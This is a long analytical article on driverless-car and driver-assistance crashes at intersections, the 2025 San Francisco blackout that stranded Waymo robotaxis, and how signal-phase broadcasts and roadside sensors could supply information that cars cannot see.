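On 3 June 2022, a driverless Cruise car in San Francisco started an unprotected left turn on a green light. A Toyota Prius was approaching from the opposite direction in a lane reserved for buses and right turns, at about 40 mph where the limit was 25. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Investigating California Crash Involving Cruise Self-Driving Taxi* places the crash at Geary Boulevard and Spruce Street and reports minor injuries in both vehicles.

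The Cruise car's sensors had detected the Prius, and its software had estimated the Prius's speed and lane. According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22E-072* (2022), the software predicted that the Prius would turn right into the street the Cruise car was entering. A safety feature called the reflexive planner braked hard to avoid a frontal collision. The Prius then left the turn lane, went straight and hit the right rear of the Cruise car, which had stopped partway through its turn.

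A wrong prediction caused this crash, so more information about the traffic lights would have done little to prevent it. A roadside camera could have confirmed the Prius's speed and lane, but the self-driving car already had that information. It would have been more useful for the Prius to transmit its driver's intended route, but the driver may have chosen that route late.

The Cruise car would have avoided the crash if it had waited for the Prius to pass before turning. Whether it should have waited depends on how far away the Prius was, which Cruise did not report. If the turn took four seconds, the car needed a gap of 45 metres for a vehicle doing 25 mph, or 72 metres for one doing 40 mph. Once the car was in the intersection, it was wrong to slow down, because it stopped in the path the Prius was about to take.

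Police found the Prius driver most at fault. Cruise still stopped its cars from making unprotected left turns, its term for permissive ones, until it updated the software in July. It said the new version would have chosen a different path and avoided the crash, but its recall filing includes no test results to support this. A longer version of the filing, Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2022), says NHTSA suggested the recall notice as a way to inform the public. NHTSA had also opened a special crash investigation, its first involving Cruise. Carrier Management (2022) notes that this is separate from the investigations NHTSA uses to decide whether a product needs a recall.

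Unlike most case reports, the filing gives a number of turns. Cruise counted one such incident in more than 123,560 driverless unprotected left turns. With only one event, the true frequency could plausibly be anywhere from about one in 22,000 turns to one in nearly five million. Cruise's count also covers only this particular failure, so it doesn't give the crash rate for left turns.

### Cruise and the fire engine

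On the night of 17 August 2023, a fire engine hit a driverless Cruise car at Turk and Polk Streets in San Francisco. The car's passenger went to hospital with injuries that Cruise believed were not severe. Police said the engine had its lights and siren on, according to Fortune's *San Francisco orders Cruise to cut robotaxi fleet by half* (2023).

Cruise's *Further update on emergency vehicle collision* (2023) says that buildings at the corner hid approaching vehicles until they were very close to the intersection. The fire engine had also moved into the oncoming lane to get past a red light, which made its path harder to predict. Cruise said its car recognised the engine almost as soon as it came into view and braked, but could not avoid the collision. A firefighter at the scene said the car had not yielded, according to CBS News' *Driverless robotaxi crashes with fire truck in San Francisco;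 Passenger injured*. Both accounts could be true if the car braked too late.

The car could also detect sirens. Cruise said the software identified this one as soon as it was distinguishable from background noise, but did not say how many seconds before the impact that was or how the car responded. It also did not publish the car's speed or the distance at which the engine came into view. Without those figures, outsiders can't calculate whether the car could have stopped after detecting the engine.

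A slower approach would probably have helped if the siren was audible early enough. Cruise's later software changes are consistent with this. Transport Topics reported that Cruise added "preemptive slowing" for emergency vehicles, and Future Transport-News reported that it added more places for the car to stop early when it detects lights or a siren near an intersection.

A radio message from the engine could have given its position and direction, and shown that it was in the wrong lane, before it came into view. Cities could add transmitters to their fire engines without waiting for ordinary drivers to buy connected cars, although the driverless cars would still need receivers.

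KQED's *Cruise Robotaxi Fleet Will Be Halved After 2 Crashes in San Francisco* reported that California's Department of Motor Vehicles asked Cruise to halve its fleet while the department investigated this crash and other incidents, and that Cruise agreed to run no more than 50 driverless cars during the day. The request shows that the department was concerned, but it does not establish what caused this crash.

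### Folsom and 11th Streets

On 3 November 2023, a driver fleeing the California Highway Patrol ran a red light in San Francisco and hit a driverless Waymo and the car beside it. The fleeing car then hit two pedestrians on the pavement, one of whom suffered major injuries. The Machine Record, a register of robot incidents, places the crash at Folsom and 11th Streets by matching press reports to Waymo's federal crash report, where the street names are redacted.

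According to Waymo's account in the federal report, reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2023), its car had stopped at a red light in the left lane, with another car on its right. Both cars started moving after the light turned green. The fleeing car came from the right, and its front left corner and left side hit the front right of the Waymo and the front of the other car. Waymo reported that its car was going 18 mph, which would take about four seconds to reach from rest at a gentle 2 m/s².

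Waymo did not report when its software first detected the fleeing car. The vehicle in the next lane was on the side the fleeing car came from and may have blocked part of the view, but the Waymo's roof sensors may have had a view over it.

The Waymo was damaged at the front, so it had probably only just reached the fleeing car's path. Stopping a few metres sooner might have kept it out of the crash, though the fleeing car could still have hit the other vehicle and the pedestrians. The human driver in the next lane also moved off on green and crashed, so this case is no evidence that a typical driver would have done better.

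The Waymo could have stopped from 18 mph in about nine metres and just under two seconds, so a two-second warning might have been enough. Neither report gives the fleeing car's speed. If it was travelling at 60 mph, a two-second warning would have required a detector to register it 54 metres before the intersection, which is twice the distance needed for the van in Mountain View.

A self-driving car can be hit even after it stops. In May 2024, a speeding car entered a San Francisco intersection as a Waymo was starting to move on a green light, and the two collided. The federal report, reproduced by Platform Aeronaut, lists the Waymo's speed as 0 mph, which suggests it had stopped before the impact.

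Some red-light runners would also be hard for a roadside detector to identify. In a January 2023 crash, described in another report on Platform Aeronaut, a driver who had stopped at a red light drove through it and hit the left rear bumper of a Waymo. The camera that Grembek and colleagues describe was triggered by a vehicle approaching at high speed. A driver who starts from the stop line gives no such warning and enters the intersection almost as soon as the car moves.

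### Crashes in 2025 and 2026

On 23 January 2026, a Waymo in Santa Monica, California, hit a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near an elementary school. The company said the child had minor injuries. NHTSA opened an investigation. Its opening summary does not place the crash at an intersection, but a parked van can hide a pedestrian at a crosswalk in the same way.

NHTSA noted that it was drop-off time and that other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles were nearby. These were good reasons to slow down before any child ran out. If the child appeared five metres ahead, the car could have stopped in time only if it was travelling at about 12 mph or less. A message could have helped only if somebody had installed a detector covering that part of the street.

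In April 2025, a cyclist and an empty Zoox vehicle collided in San Francisco. Zoox reported that the cyclist had stopped beside the vehicle at a red light, set off before the light turned green, and then veered into the vehicle's path when it was nearly through the intersection. By this account, the cyclist was in plain view at the start, and a roadside sensor could not have predicted the swerve.

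Some drivers break the rules so badly that a slower approach offers little protection. Waymo's federal report, reproduced in The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash*, describes a September 2026 collision in Los Angeles. An SUV travelling at high speed crossed three lanes at an intersection and hit a Waymo head-on, although the Waymo had begun to slow down. The SUV's driver went to hospital with reported serious injuries. The Waymo would probably have had to move out of the SUV's path to avoid the collision, and the report does not show whether it had room.

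Two months later in Phoenix, an oncoming vehicle hit a Waymo that had stopped at a traffic light and pushed it into another Waymo. Three people went to hospital, one with life-threatening injuries. Police said speed may have contributed but were still investigating, according to The Machine Record's *A four-vehicle crash involving two Waymo robotaxis stopped at an intersection*. The Waymo was already stationary, so slowing down could not have helped, and a warning would have been useful only if the car had room and time to move out of the way.

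The table compares the main cases. Its last two columns are judgements based on incomplete accounts. Counting the cases in which a message might have helped does not give an estimate of how many crashes messages would prevent across a fleet.

| Crash | What the car could detect | Would a slower approach have helped? | Would a message have helped? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tempe, 2017 | The Honda, from about 10 feet before the stop line | Probably | Yes, if it reported the blind zone or warned the Honda driver |
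| Mountain View, 2016 | The van, before it ran the light | Possibly | Probably, with two seconds' notice |
| San Francisco left turn, 2022 | The Prius, including its speed and lane | Only by waiting before the turn | Probably not |
| San Francisco fire engine, 2023 | The siren, and the engine once it was near the corner | Probably | Yes, if the engine sent its position |
| Folsom and 11th, 2023 | Not reported | Possibly | Possibly, with a detector far enough back |
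| Santa Monica, 2026 | The child, after emerging from behind the SUV | Probably | Only with a detector on that part of the street |
| Los Angeles, 2026 | The SUV, in time to begin slowing | Probably not | Probably not |
| Phoenix, 2026 | Not reported | No, it had already stopped | Probably not |

A warning also has to reach someone who is likely to act on it. The Honda driver in Tempe thought the lane was empty and would probably have stopped for a sign showing that it wasn't. The driver at Folsom and 11th was fleeing the police and had already ignored a red light, so a warning there would have had to reach the people with the green light.

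## Misread signals and signals without power

A car can fail at an intersection even when nothing hides the other road users. Its software may misread a visible traffic light, or the car may stop in the road to wait for confirmation of a decision it could have made alone. A federal investigation of Tesla's driver assistance system covers misread lights, among other possible errors. During a power cut in San Francisco, cars waiting for confirmation blocked streets.

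### Teslas that entered on red

On 7 October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation into Full Self-Driving (FSD), Tesla's supervised driver assistance system. The investigation covers about 2.9 million cars. FSD can follow a whole route, including through intersections, but the driver remains responsible for obeying traffic law.

NHTSA began with 58 incidents, which it summarised in *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025). Of these, 44 came from owners' complaints and the rest from crash reports and the media. Fourteen involved a crash or fire, and there were 23 injuries and no deaths in all.

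In six of the crashes, a Tesla using FSD approached a red light, continued into the intersection and collided with another vehicle. Four of the six caused injuries. At least some of the cars had stopped completely before entering. Another 18 complaints and one media report described cars that did not stop fully, did not stay stopped until the light changed, or did not correctly detect the light and show it on the driver's screen. Other reports described cars that entered oncoming lanes or went straight from turn-only lanes.

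The total had reached 80 by 3 December, when NHTSA sent Tesla a long list of questions, including some about violations at railway crossings, in *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025). Tesla had until 19 January 2026 to answer. According to the Chinese news portal Sina's *288万辆特斯拉被调查* (2026), Tesla said it had to review about 8,313 records by hand, and NHTSA extended the deadline to 23 February.

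On 2 September 2026, Sina reported that the investigation was still a preliminary evaluation, the earliest stage, and had not led to a recall. NHTSA can close a case at this stage or upgrade it to an engineering analysis. According to Electrek, the Tesla investigation that NHTSA upgraded in March 2026 was a separate one, about how FSD performs in poor visibility. NHTSA listed nine crashes in that case, one of them fatal.

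The 80 reports are not enough to calculate a failure rate. Some owners never complain, and a driver who brakes in time may think the failure too minor to report. NHTSA asked Tesla how many miles its customers drove each month with FSD engaged. That figure would help in estimating a rate, but the number of traffic lights the cars encountered would be more useful.

Tesla has published one set of tests that included traffic lights. In *Article 39*, it reports over 230,000 encounters with features such as traffic lights, roundabouts and crosswalks on fixed routes in six European cities, with no safety-critical events and a pass rate above 99%. If the encounters were independent, that result would be compatible with a true rate of up to about one event in 77,000 encounters. If the 1.48 million paying FSD users reported by Sina each passed ten traffic lights a day with FSD engaged, that rate would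 produce about 190 dangerous events a day. The tests are encouraging but too few to rule out a fault that appears at a small number of unusual intersections.

### What the Joppa cases show

Several of the incidents happened at one intersection in Joppa, Maryland. NHTSA consulted the Maryland Transportation Authority and the state police and wrote that the problem "may be repeatable". It understood that Tesla had since acted to fix the problem there.

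The United States has hundreds of thousands of traffic signals, so random lapses would rarely produce several incidents at the same one. Something about the Joppa intersection probably triggered the fault, perhaps the position of the lights, the layout of the lanes, an error in Tesla's map or the angle of the sun. NHTSA has not published a cause.

Three different errors could send a car through a red light:

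- The software could misread the colour, for example because the sun is shining on the lens.
- It could read a green light correctly but apply it to the wrong lane. A car waiting to turn left may face a red arrow for its own lane, a round green for the lanes beside it, and another green at the next intersection down the road.
- It could identify the right light as red and still move off, because the part of the software that plans the car's movements made a mistake.

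Sina says investigators inferred that the fault might lie in the decision to go, because some cars had stopped before going. Neither of NHTSA's documents contains that inference. In December the agency was still asking Tesla what signals the software had perceived in each crash, whether it had perceived them accurately and whether they conflicted with the map.

A car that stops at a red light and then drives off before it changes has probably detected the red at some point, but that doesn't show what went wrong afterwards. The software could have misread the same light a few seconds later, or responded to a neighbouring lane's green light.

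Owners' complaints offer a few more clues, but they are unverified. *NHTSA ODI #11664345* (2025), vindecoder.site's copy of a complaint from the federal database, describes a Model Y that waited at the front of the left lane for about 45 seconds, then suddenly accelerated through the red light. There was no cross traffic, so the lane beside the car may have had a green light, and the software may have followed it.

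That explanation fits a complaint from January 2026, after Tesla's action at Joppa, less well. In vindecoder.site's *NHTSA ODI #11709468* (2026), the driver reports that the car stopped at a left-turn light, then accelerated into the intersection while the light was red and cross traffic was flowing on green. If so, the through lanes beside the Tesla should also have had a red. The software must have misread a colour, followed a light that wasn't meant for its lane, or planned badly. An earlier complaint, *NHTSA ODI #11651551* (2025), describes a similar left turn in which cross traffic had to brake hard.

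Another owner reported in *NHTSA ODI #11656974* (2025) that the car approached a red light at about 70 mph without slowing down. The owner braked and stopped at the intersection, and wrote that dashcam footage confirmed the system had failed to recognise the light. Footage can show that the light was red and that the car kept going, but only Tesla's logs could show what the software detected.

NHTSA's request covers the records that would separate these explanations:

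| Possible error | What the car's records would show | Would a SPaT message correct it? |
|---|---|---|
| Misread the colour of its own light | A green reading while the light was red | Yes, if the software gives the message enough weight |
| Followed a light for another lane | A correct green reading, matched to the wrong lane | Yes, if the car knows which lane it is in |
| Acted wrongly on a correct reading | A red reading together with a plan to go | No, because the software already had the information |

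A SPaT message comes from the signal controller, so glare or an awkwardly placed light can't corrupt it. The simplest way to use it would be as a veto, with the car going only if both its cameras and the message indicated a green for its lane. That would turn many misreadings into delays. It could even stop some planning mistakes, but a rule that the car must never enter on a light its own cameras read as red could do that without a radio.

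The veto would fail if the car misidentified its lane, or if whoever set up the broadcast matched a signal to the wrong lane. It would also have no effect at an intersection without a transmitter. In the January complaint, the cross traffic alone should have kept the car waiting, regardless of how the software classified the light.

### The driver and the sensors

These cases involve both the software and a human driver, so they don't show how driverless cars perform. NHTSA is examining whether FSD sometimes acts so unexpectedly that the driver has no real chance to supervise it.

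The driver's chance of stopping the car in time depends on how the car fails. Suppose a car stopped at a red light wrongly accelerates at 2 m/s², and the driver takes 1.5 seconds to notice and brake. The car has then moved a little over 2 metres, and firm braking stops it within another metre. If the driver takes 2.5 seconds, the car stops more than 8 metres from where it started, probably in the path of cross traffic. The slower reaction seems quite possible after 45 uneventful seconds at the light.

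Approaching at 70 mph is harder. A car that brakes comfortably at 3 m/s² must start about 163 metres before the stop line. A driver who reacts in one second and brakes twice as hard can still stop from about 113 metres. The car covers the 50 metres between those points in 1.6 seconds, which is all the time the driver has to tell that the software is late and not just about to brake. A cautious driver would take over sooner, but one who did so at every red light would get little use from the system.

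FSD also differs from Waymo's system in relying on cameras alone (Levin, 2025, *Tesla Has Big Robotaxi Dreams. FSD Is Running Red Lights*). Cars with lidar still need cameras to read the colour of a light, so lidar might not have prevented these incidents. Lidar and a detailed map could help the software work out where each signal hangs and which lane it serves, and lidar gives a second way to detect cross traffic. They would help most with lane errors and least with a misread colour. Until NHTSA or Tesla publishes the cause, we can't tell from the Joppa cases how much the choice of sensors contributed.

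### The San Francisco power cut

The power cut of 20 December 2025 began with a fire at a substation of the local utility, PG&E, and affected about 30% of San Francisco. Traffic lights went dark across the city. Police officers directed traffic at some intersections, and the city's emergency department advised people to stay at home.

Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, treating them as four-way stops and sometimes asking remote staff to confirm. Waymo wrote in *Autonomously navigating the real world* that it had set up these checks "out of an abundance of caution" when its service was new, and that they had worked well in smaller outages. This time, so many requests arrived at once that staff fell behind, and cars waited in the road for answers. Waymo eventually suspended the service, had its cars pull over and park, and returned them to depots in waves.

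The city's Board of Supervisors held a hearing on 2 March 2026. According to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority, people had to retrieve Waymo cars in at least 63 instances, and the city's first responders moved at least two. At least three cars directly hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the outage.

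SFCTA also says that "over 1500 Waymo robotaxis stalled" at dark intersections or in traffic lanes. That seems too high for a count of cars, since news reports put the whole Bay Area fleet nearer 800, and Waymo had only about 3,000 cars in all its cities two months later. The figure is more likely the number of stalls, with many cars stopping more than once, though neither the city nor Waymo has confirmed this.

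If it does count stalls, there was about one for every five dark signals the cars crossed. At most about one stall in 24 would then have ended with a recorded retrieval, so most would have cleared in some other way. A stall could have lasted 20 seconds or two hours, though, and that difference matters to other drivers and ambulance crews. Supervisors asked how long the disabled cars had obstructed traffic, but Waymo's representatives declined to say.

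### Why the cars waited

Waymo also declined to tell the hearing how many remote staff it has for each car. By a rough calculation, the 70 or so agents on duty at any time could probably have handled the requests if they had arrived evenly. Suppose the cars crossed the 7,000 signals over six hours, or about 19 a minute. Even if every crossing had needed a confirmation that took an agent two minutes, 39 agents could have kept up.

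So something else made the queue grow. The requests may have come in bursts or taken much longer than two minutes each, or many agents may have been busy with cars in other cities. Cars stuck behind other cars may also have asked for help. Delays build up quickly once requests arrive faster than staff can answer them. If staff can answer 30 requests a minute and 40 arrive, 150 cars are waiting after 15 minutes, and the last of them will wait five minutes.

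Queues of requests for help can also grow because a car waiting in a traffic lane blocks other cars, which may then need help too. Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar who studies automated driving, argues in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that the industry often manages such queues badly. In pictures from that Saturday, Smith noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others. Answering requests in order of arrival works poorly then, because staff may need to free the car at the front before they can usefully advise the cars behind it. A system that handles each car separately can't identify which one is at the front.

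Smith offered two other explanations and acknowledged that both were speculative. The power cut might have disabled the wireless network, leaving the cars unable to receive advice. Or the cars might have received the advice but rejected it as unsafe. Waymo's account of a backlog supports the explanation about queues, but the others could still apply to some of the cars.

The stops also raise the question of which level of driving automation the system belongs to. A level 4 car must deal with its own failures, if necessary by bringing itself to a reasonably safe stop, while a level 3 car can rely on a person to step in. Smith argues that a car that pauses in a live traffic lane to wait for advice, where a human driver would not, arguably belongs at level 3. He wants the industry's standard to set a minimum for what counts as a safe stop. The ambulance delay is a good argument for one, because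 a stationary car can do serious harm by blocking the way, even though it is unlikely to injure anybody by hitting them.

The same surge also affected the hotline for emergency crews. City officials told the hearing that Waymo took almost an hour to respond in one case. The company apologised and said it had since adjusted its software, given hotline staff more training and introduced a system for handling the most urgent problems first. It agreed with the city that firefighters and police should not have to remove stranded robotaxis. It would not say when it would have more capacity to respond.

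### What the cars didn't know

Hesitation alone may not fully explain how the cars behaved in the blackout, although some evidence points to it. The cars detected that the lights were dark and followed the simple rule for dark lights thousands of times without help. This suggests that they had enough information and that the confirmation step was at fault.

A car at a dark signal can see that its own lights are out, but it often can't see whether the lights facing the cross street are out too. If a fault has affected only the lights on its own approach, drivers on the cross street may still have a green and no reason to stop. If the power is out across the district, they face dark signals too and should treat the intersection as a four-way stop. This is an unusual case of the gap the Berkeley engineers described, in which a car doesn't know the full signal phase. Human drivers work out what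 has happened by noticing whether the shops and street lamps are also dark, and by watching what other drivers do.

Waymo hasn't explained exactly what its cars were uncertain about. The company then began sending them information about regional outages so that they could go through dark intersections "more decisively", which suggests that they were partly unsure whether the lights on the other approaches were also dark. A car that knows about the outage has good reason to expect that they are, but it still has to watch whether each driver stops.

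The remedy therefore treats the problem as partly one of missing information, although Waymo could also have hired more staff or let the cars proceed without asking. The right remedy for such a failure depends on its cause, which may not be clear from the car's behaviour alone. In vindecoder.site's *NHTSA ODI #11720989* (2026), a Tesla owner describes a car that hesitated and then braked abruptly during a left turn on a green arrow, nearly causing a rear-end crash. The owner suspected that sunlight on the signal had made it hard to read. If that is right, the car hesitated because it misread the signal, and a SPaT message might have prevented the error. The message would not have helped a Waymo that had read everything correctly and was waiting in a queue for a human's approval.

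### Whether the fleet is still sensor-only

A Waymo that uses outage information still counts as a sensor-only vehicle, because the information comes from its operator and describes a lasting condition, much like a map update about a closed road.

Saying that these cars rely only on their own sensors and maps hides a dependence on wireless links. Developers have insisted that a car must be able to drive without a live connection, and Waymo's cars can avoid collisions without one. But on 20 December, some of them could not keep moving without a connection because they were waiting for people to answer their requests for help. Information about power outages should reduce the number of such requests, but it also has to arrive over a wireless link. A sensible design would let the car decide for itself if neither the outage notice nor the answer arrives, perhaps after a fixed number of seconds,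 and pull out of the traffic lane if it still can't proceed.

### Roadside radios in a power cut

A roadside radio would probably have been little help that Saturday. It normally shares a power supply with the traffic lights, so without a backup it would have stopped transmitting when they went dark. From the missing transmission alone, a car could not tell whether the power was out, the radio was broken or the intersection had never had one. If its camera also showed a dark signal, the car could guess, but not confirm, that the whole intersection had lost power.

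Batteries would change this less than one might expect. A battery that runs the whole cabinet also keeps the lights on, at least for a while, so there is no dark signal to explain. The radio would help when a small battery powers only the radio and the equipment needed to detect the failure. Such a battery is much easier to provide, because a radio uses little electricity, and the radio could broadcast that every approach was dark, which the cars didn't know.

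Even then, the broadcast would not describe what the police were doing. An officer waving traffic through overrides a four-way stop, and the car has to detect and interpret the gestures itself. Waymo's November 2026 recall, which partly concerned manually controlled intersections, shows that its software still had trouble with this almost a year after the power cut.

Waymo's choice of remedy, a notice sent over the mobile network, is reasonable because it does not require equipment at every intersection. However, it relies on mobile masts having power and on somebody knowing where the outage is. A utility's outage map may show a whole neighbourhood as dark when some of its signals are still working, so the cars would have to treat the notice as a reason to expect unlit signals, but go by what their cameras detect if it differs.

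### Blocked streets without a crash

San Francisco had another large jam involving Waymo cars on 4 July 2026, during the city's holiday celebrations. Idling cars ran out of charge in the gridlock and blocked traffic for hours, according to Trock (2026), in *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam*. The jam doesn't test the outage notices, because no map update or signal broadcast can move a car with a flat battery. But it suggests that preparing for one kind of emergency had not made the fleet ready for emergencies in general.

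Mayor Daniel Lurie responded by asking California for statewide rules on how driverless cars operate during major events and emergencies, according to *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (ABC7 San Francisco, 2026). *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos* (Pho, 2026) describes a proposal later that month for federal standards meant to keep robotaxis from blocking first responders.

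Any such rules will need measurements that operators don't now publish, since crash rates leave out cases like the delayed ambulance. A useful record would show how long each car stood obstructing traffic, whether it was waiting for remote staff, and how long they took to answer. Waymo presumably has most of this in its logs. With this data, a city could tell whether a fleet keeps its crash rate low partly by delaying other traffic.

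## How signals and roadside sensors can send a car what it cannot see

A roadside radio can broadcast the state of every light at an intersection and the positions of road users that a car's own sensors can't detect, but it is little use in a power cut. The information also passes through several devices before it reaches the software that plans the car's path, and each device can delay or corrupt it.

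### From the signal cabinet to the car

When the signal controller turns a northbound car's light yellow, it also sends a record of the change to the roadside unit. The unit puts the record into a SPaT message, adds a digital signature and broadcasts it. A receiver in the car checks the signature, uses a map of the intersection to find which signal applies to the car's lane, and passes the result to the planner.

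The published US standard for connected intersections (CI) is the *CI Implementation Guide* from the Institute of Transportation Engineers (ITE). It requires about ten SPaT messages a second and allows up to 300 milliseconds (ms) between a change in the lights and the broadcast that reports it. Cars must be able to receive the messages at least ten seconds before reaching the stop line. Where the limit is 40 mph, engineers may assume a speed of 47 mph, so the messages must carry 210 metres. An unapproved draft of the next version, SAE International's *Connected Intersections Implementation Guide* (2026), would shorten the permitted delay to 175 ms. ITE offered the final drafts for review in June 2026.

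Real equipment doesn't always meet these limits. Utah Department of Transportation's *Enabling Trust and Deployment Through Verified Connected Intersections* (2025) describes tests in which engineers logged the switches that power the lamps and compared them with the messages received over the air. The longest gap between received broadcasts was 18.4 seconds, although the log showed that the roadside unit had received all the data it needed. A car doing 40 mph covers 330 metres in that time, so it could approach and cross the intersection without receiving any messages.

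In another case, a message spent about six seconds inside the roadside unit. A yellow light often lasts about four seconds, so a message that late could indicate green when the light was already red. Each message carries a timestamp, so a car can discard messages that are too old if its clock agrees with the controller's. The Utah team also found problems with the controllers' clocks that only the manufacturer could fix.

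Some errors began in the controller. During preemption, when a signal changes its normal sequence to let a fire engine or train through, one intersection sent end times that were far too late. At another, the end times for all 114 yellow lights for through traffic missed the 100 ms accuracy target. The team did not manage to verify a whole corridor of intersections as planned, but judged them very close to passing.

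Information about a hidden cyclist must go through more steps before it reaches the car. A roadside camera or lidar must record the scene, and a computer must then find the cyclist and work out their position on the road. If several sensors cover the intersection, they should record at the same moment. *CoInfra* (2025) reports that unsynchronised roadside sensors took their readings nearly 100 ms apart, while a shared trigger reduced the difference to under 20 ms. A car doing 40 mph moves 1.8 metres in 100 ms, so a computer that combined the unsynchronised readings could put the same car in two places.

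Radio can work where cameras have no view. In a trial described in *Cooperative Robotics Reinforced by Collective Perception for Traffic Moderation* (2026), a robot directed merging traffic using messages from a car and from roadside cameras. The messages arrived regularly even though no part of the system had a direct line of sight to the others. The trial used only one connected car, so it did not test a crowded radio channel.

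### What the messages contain

A SPaT message gives each signal's current state, its next state, and the earliest and latest times the change could happen. It distinguishes protected turns from permissive ones, so a car waiting to turn left can tell whether oncoming traffic also has a green. It can also indicate that the signals are flashing, that preemption is under way, or that someone is operating the controller by hand. The indication of manual control could help with the manually controlled intersections in Waymo's recall, but not when an officer directs traffic from the road without touching the controller.

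SPaT messages identify signals by number, so a driverless car also needs a MAP message to match the numbers to the lights, even though it already has a detailed map. The intersection sends the MAP message about once a second. It describes the centre line of each lane, the crosswalks, the permitted manoeuvres and the signal that controls each manoeuvre.

Connected vehicles broadcast their position, speed, heading, size and acceleration. In the United States, this broadcast is called a basic safety message. Its core fields can also include the steering angle and whether the brakes are on, but not the driver's intended route.

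Roadside sensors and cars with good sensors can also send lists of the objects they detect. This is called cooperative perception, and it can cover cyclists, pedestrians and old cars that transmit nothing. Sending more of the underlying sensor data can improve accuracy, but it takes longer than sending a short list of positions and speeds. *Latency-Aware Digital Twin-Assisted Cooperative Perception for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) examines this trade-off.

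A collision warning gives the car a conclusion, such as that an approaching van is likely to run the red light. This saves the car some calculation but requires it to rely on a judgement made elsewhere. Wang, Karlsson and colleagues (2026), in *ITS Fairy*, designed a service that avoids this reliance. A server compares the road users it has on record with those a car has reported detecting. If the car has not reported a road user, and their paths would bring the two within five metres of each other in the next ten seconds, the server sends the car that road user's position and speed. The car's usual software then decides what to do.

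*How Roadside Units Enhance Intersection Safety?* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that gives roadside equipment far more authority. A computer beside the intersection combines lidar data with reports from connected cars and sends the cars driving commands. This may help to coordinate traffic, but a roadside error could then affect how every connected car drives. A car that must also cross thousands of unequipped intersections seems better off receiving information and keeping control of its own driving.

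The table matches the gaps that the Berkeley engineers identified to the messages that could fill them.

| What the car lacks | Message that could supply it | What would remain uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| The lights facing other approaches | SPaT, with the MAP message | Whether anyone is there, and whether they will obey |
| The time of the next change | SPaT | The exact time, if the signal is actuated |
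| A hidden vehicle that has a transmitter | The vehicle's position broadcast | The driver's intended route |
| A hidden cyclist, pedestrian or unconnected car | An object list, or a message that the blind zone is empty | Anyone the roadside sensors miss |
| Someone about to run a red light | A collision warning | Whether the driver will brake at the last moment |

### Estimating when the light will change

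At an actuated signal, the time of the next change may depend on vehicles that have not arrived yet, so the controller can only estimate it.

In *Estimating Phase Duration for SPaT Messages*, Ibrahim, Kalathil and colleagues (2017) made such estimates from two months of records at an intersection in Montgomery County, Maryland. The side street's phase, including yellow and red clearance, lasted at least about 35 seconds to give pedestrians time to cross. Each additional vehicle the detectors registered could extend it by five seconds. At the start of the phase, the message would give 35 seconds as the earliest end, 45.5 as the latest and 38.1 as the likely one.

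The estimate should change as the phase goes on. If d is the length of the phase and t is the time that has already passed, the expected time remaining is

E[d | d > t] − t

which is the average length of all past phases that lasted longer than t, minus t. Many phases at this intersection ended at around 35 seconds. One that was still running after that had probably been extended, so the expected time remaining suddenly rose by about 2.5 seconds. A driver watching a countdown would have seen it fall to about three seconds and then jump back above five.

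The best estimate of when a phase will end depends on its use, and isn't always the average. A car approaching a green light may have to brake hard if the green ends sooner than predicted, but loses little if it lasts longer. Ibrahim and colleagues therefore assign a penalty c₁ to each second of underestimate and c₂ to each second of overestimate. The best estimate is then the time by which a fraction c₁/(c₁ + c₂) of phases have ended. If overestimates are penalized four times as heavily, the fraction is one-fifth. In the Maryland data, this gives 35 seconds at the start of the phase, and 38 seconds if the phase is still running after 36 seconds. Drivers waiting on the cross street for the same phase to end would want a later estimate, so that they don't expect their green too soon. Ibrahim and colleagues therefore suggest that an intersection might broadcast more than one estimate.

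A cautious car would plan around the earliest time its green light could end and use the likely end time only to decide whether to ease off or keep going. At a red light, it should wait until the light has changed and the cross traffic is stopping, even if a message predicts green.

The earliest end time can be too cautious to be useful. Under the published standard, an actuated signal with no fixed minimum left to run may give an earliest end only a tenth of a second away. The standard addresses this with an assured green period. If the controller receives a position broadcast from a car in a set zone before the intersection, and has not already begun to end the green, it guarantees that the green will last at least a certain time longer. The car must therefore transmit as well as receive. Preemption can still override the estimates.

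### What a delay costs

A hidden car doing 40 mph moves about 1.8 metres every 100 ms. If a message takes 300 ms to reach the planner, the car is by then more than five metres from where the roadside sensor detected it. A planner that recalculates five times a second, like the design by Nyberg and colleagues described earlier, may take up to another 200 ms to use the message after it arrives.

The car's software can correct much of this error if the message includes a speed and a timestamp. It can move the hidden vehicle's reported position forward by 5.4 metres, leaving only the error caused by changes in the vehicle's speed or direction. Even if the driver of that vehicle braked at 6 m/s² for the whole 300 ms, the corrected position would be off by less than 30 centimetres.

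A message that a blind zone is empty can't be corrected in the same way, because it reports no vehicle whose position could be moved forward. Somebody may have entered the zone since the sensor checked it. If a turn takes four seconds and the message is delayed by 300 ms, the detectors must cover 77 metres instead of 72 to allow for a car approaching at 40 mph.

Delay also shortens warnings. If a two-second warning about a red-light runner arrives 300 ms late, the highest speed at which a car can still stop in time drops from 40 mph to 32 mph, assuming the reaction time and braking used earlier. *Cooperative Safety Intelligence over V2X Networks* (2025), a survey, lists 100 ms as the longest acceptable delay for an intersection collision warning. Yu and colleagues measured a decision delay of about 42 ms in their roadside system, so that limit looks achievable if sensing and transmission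 are also fast.

Lost messages have a similar effect to late ones, because the car has to work with old information until the next message arrives. In the *ITS Fairy* simulations, Wang and colleagues deleted up to 80% of the messages at random. The cars kept most of the benefit when the server checked for missing road users ten times a second, but lost most of it at 100 to 120 km/h when the server checked once a second. Probability explains much of this difference. If 80% of messages are lost, the chance of receiving none for a whole second is about 11% when ten are sent each second, compared with 80% when one is sent.

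Those tests simulated a lane merge, and real losses are unlikely to be so evenly spread. A truck may block the radio for several seconds, or a roadside unit may stop transmitting, as happened in Utah. Sending messages more often doesn't help with a long gap. Heavy traffic can also reduce the information a car receives, because vehicles' radios transmit less often when the channel is crowded.

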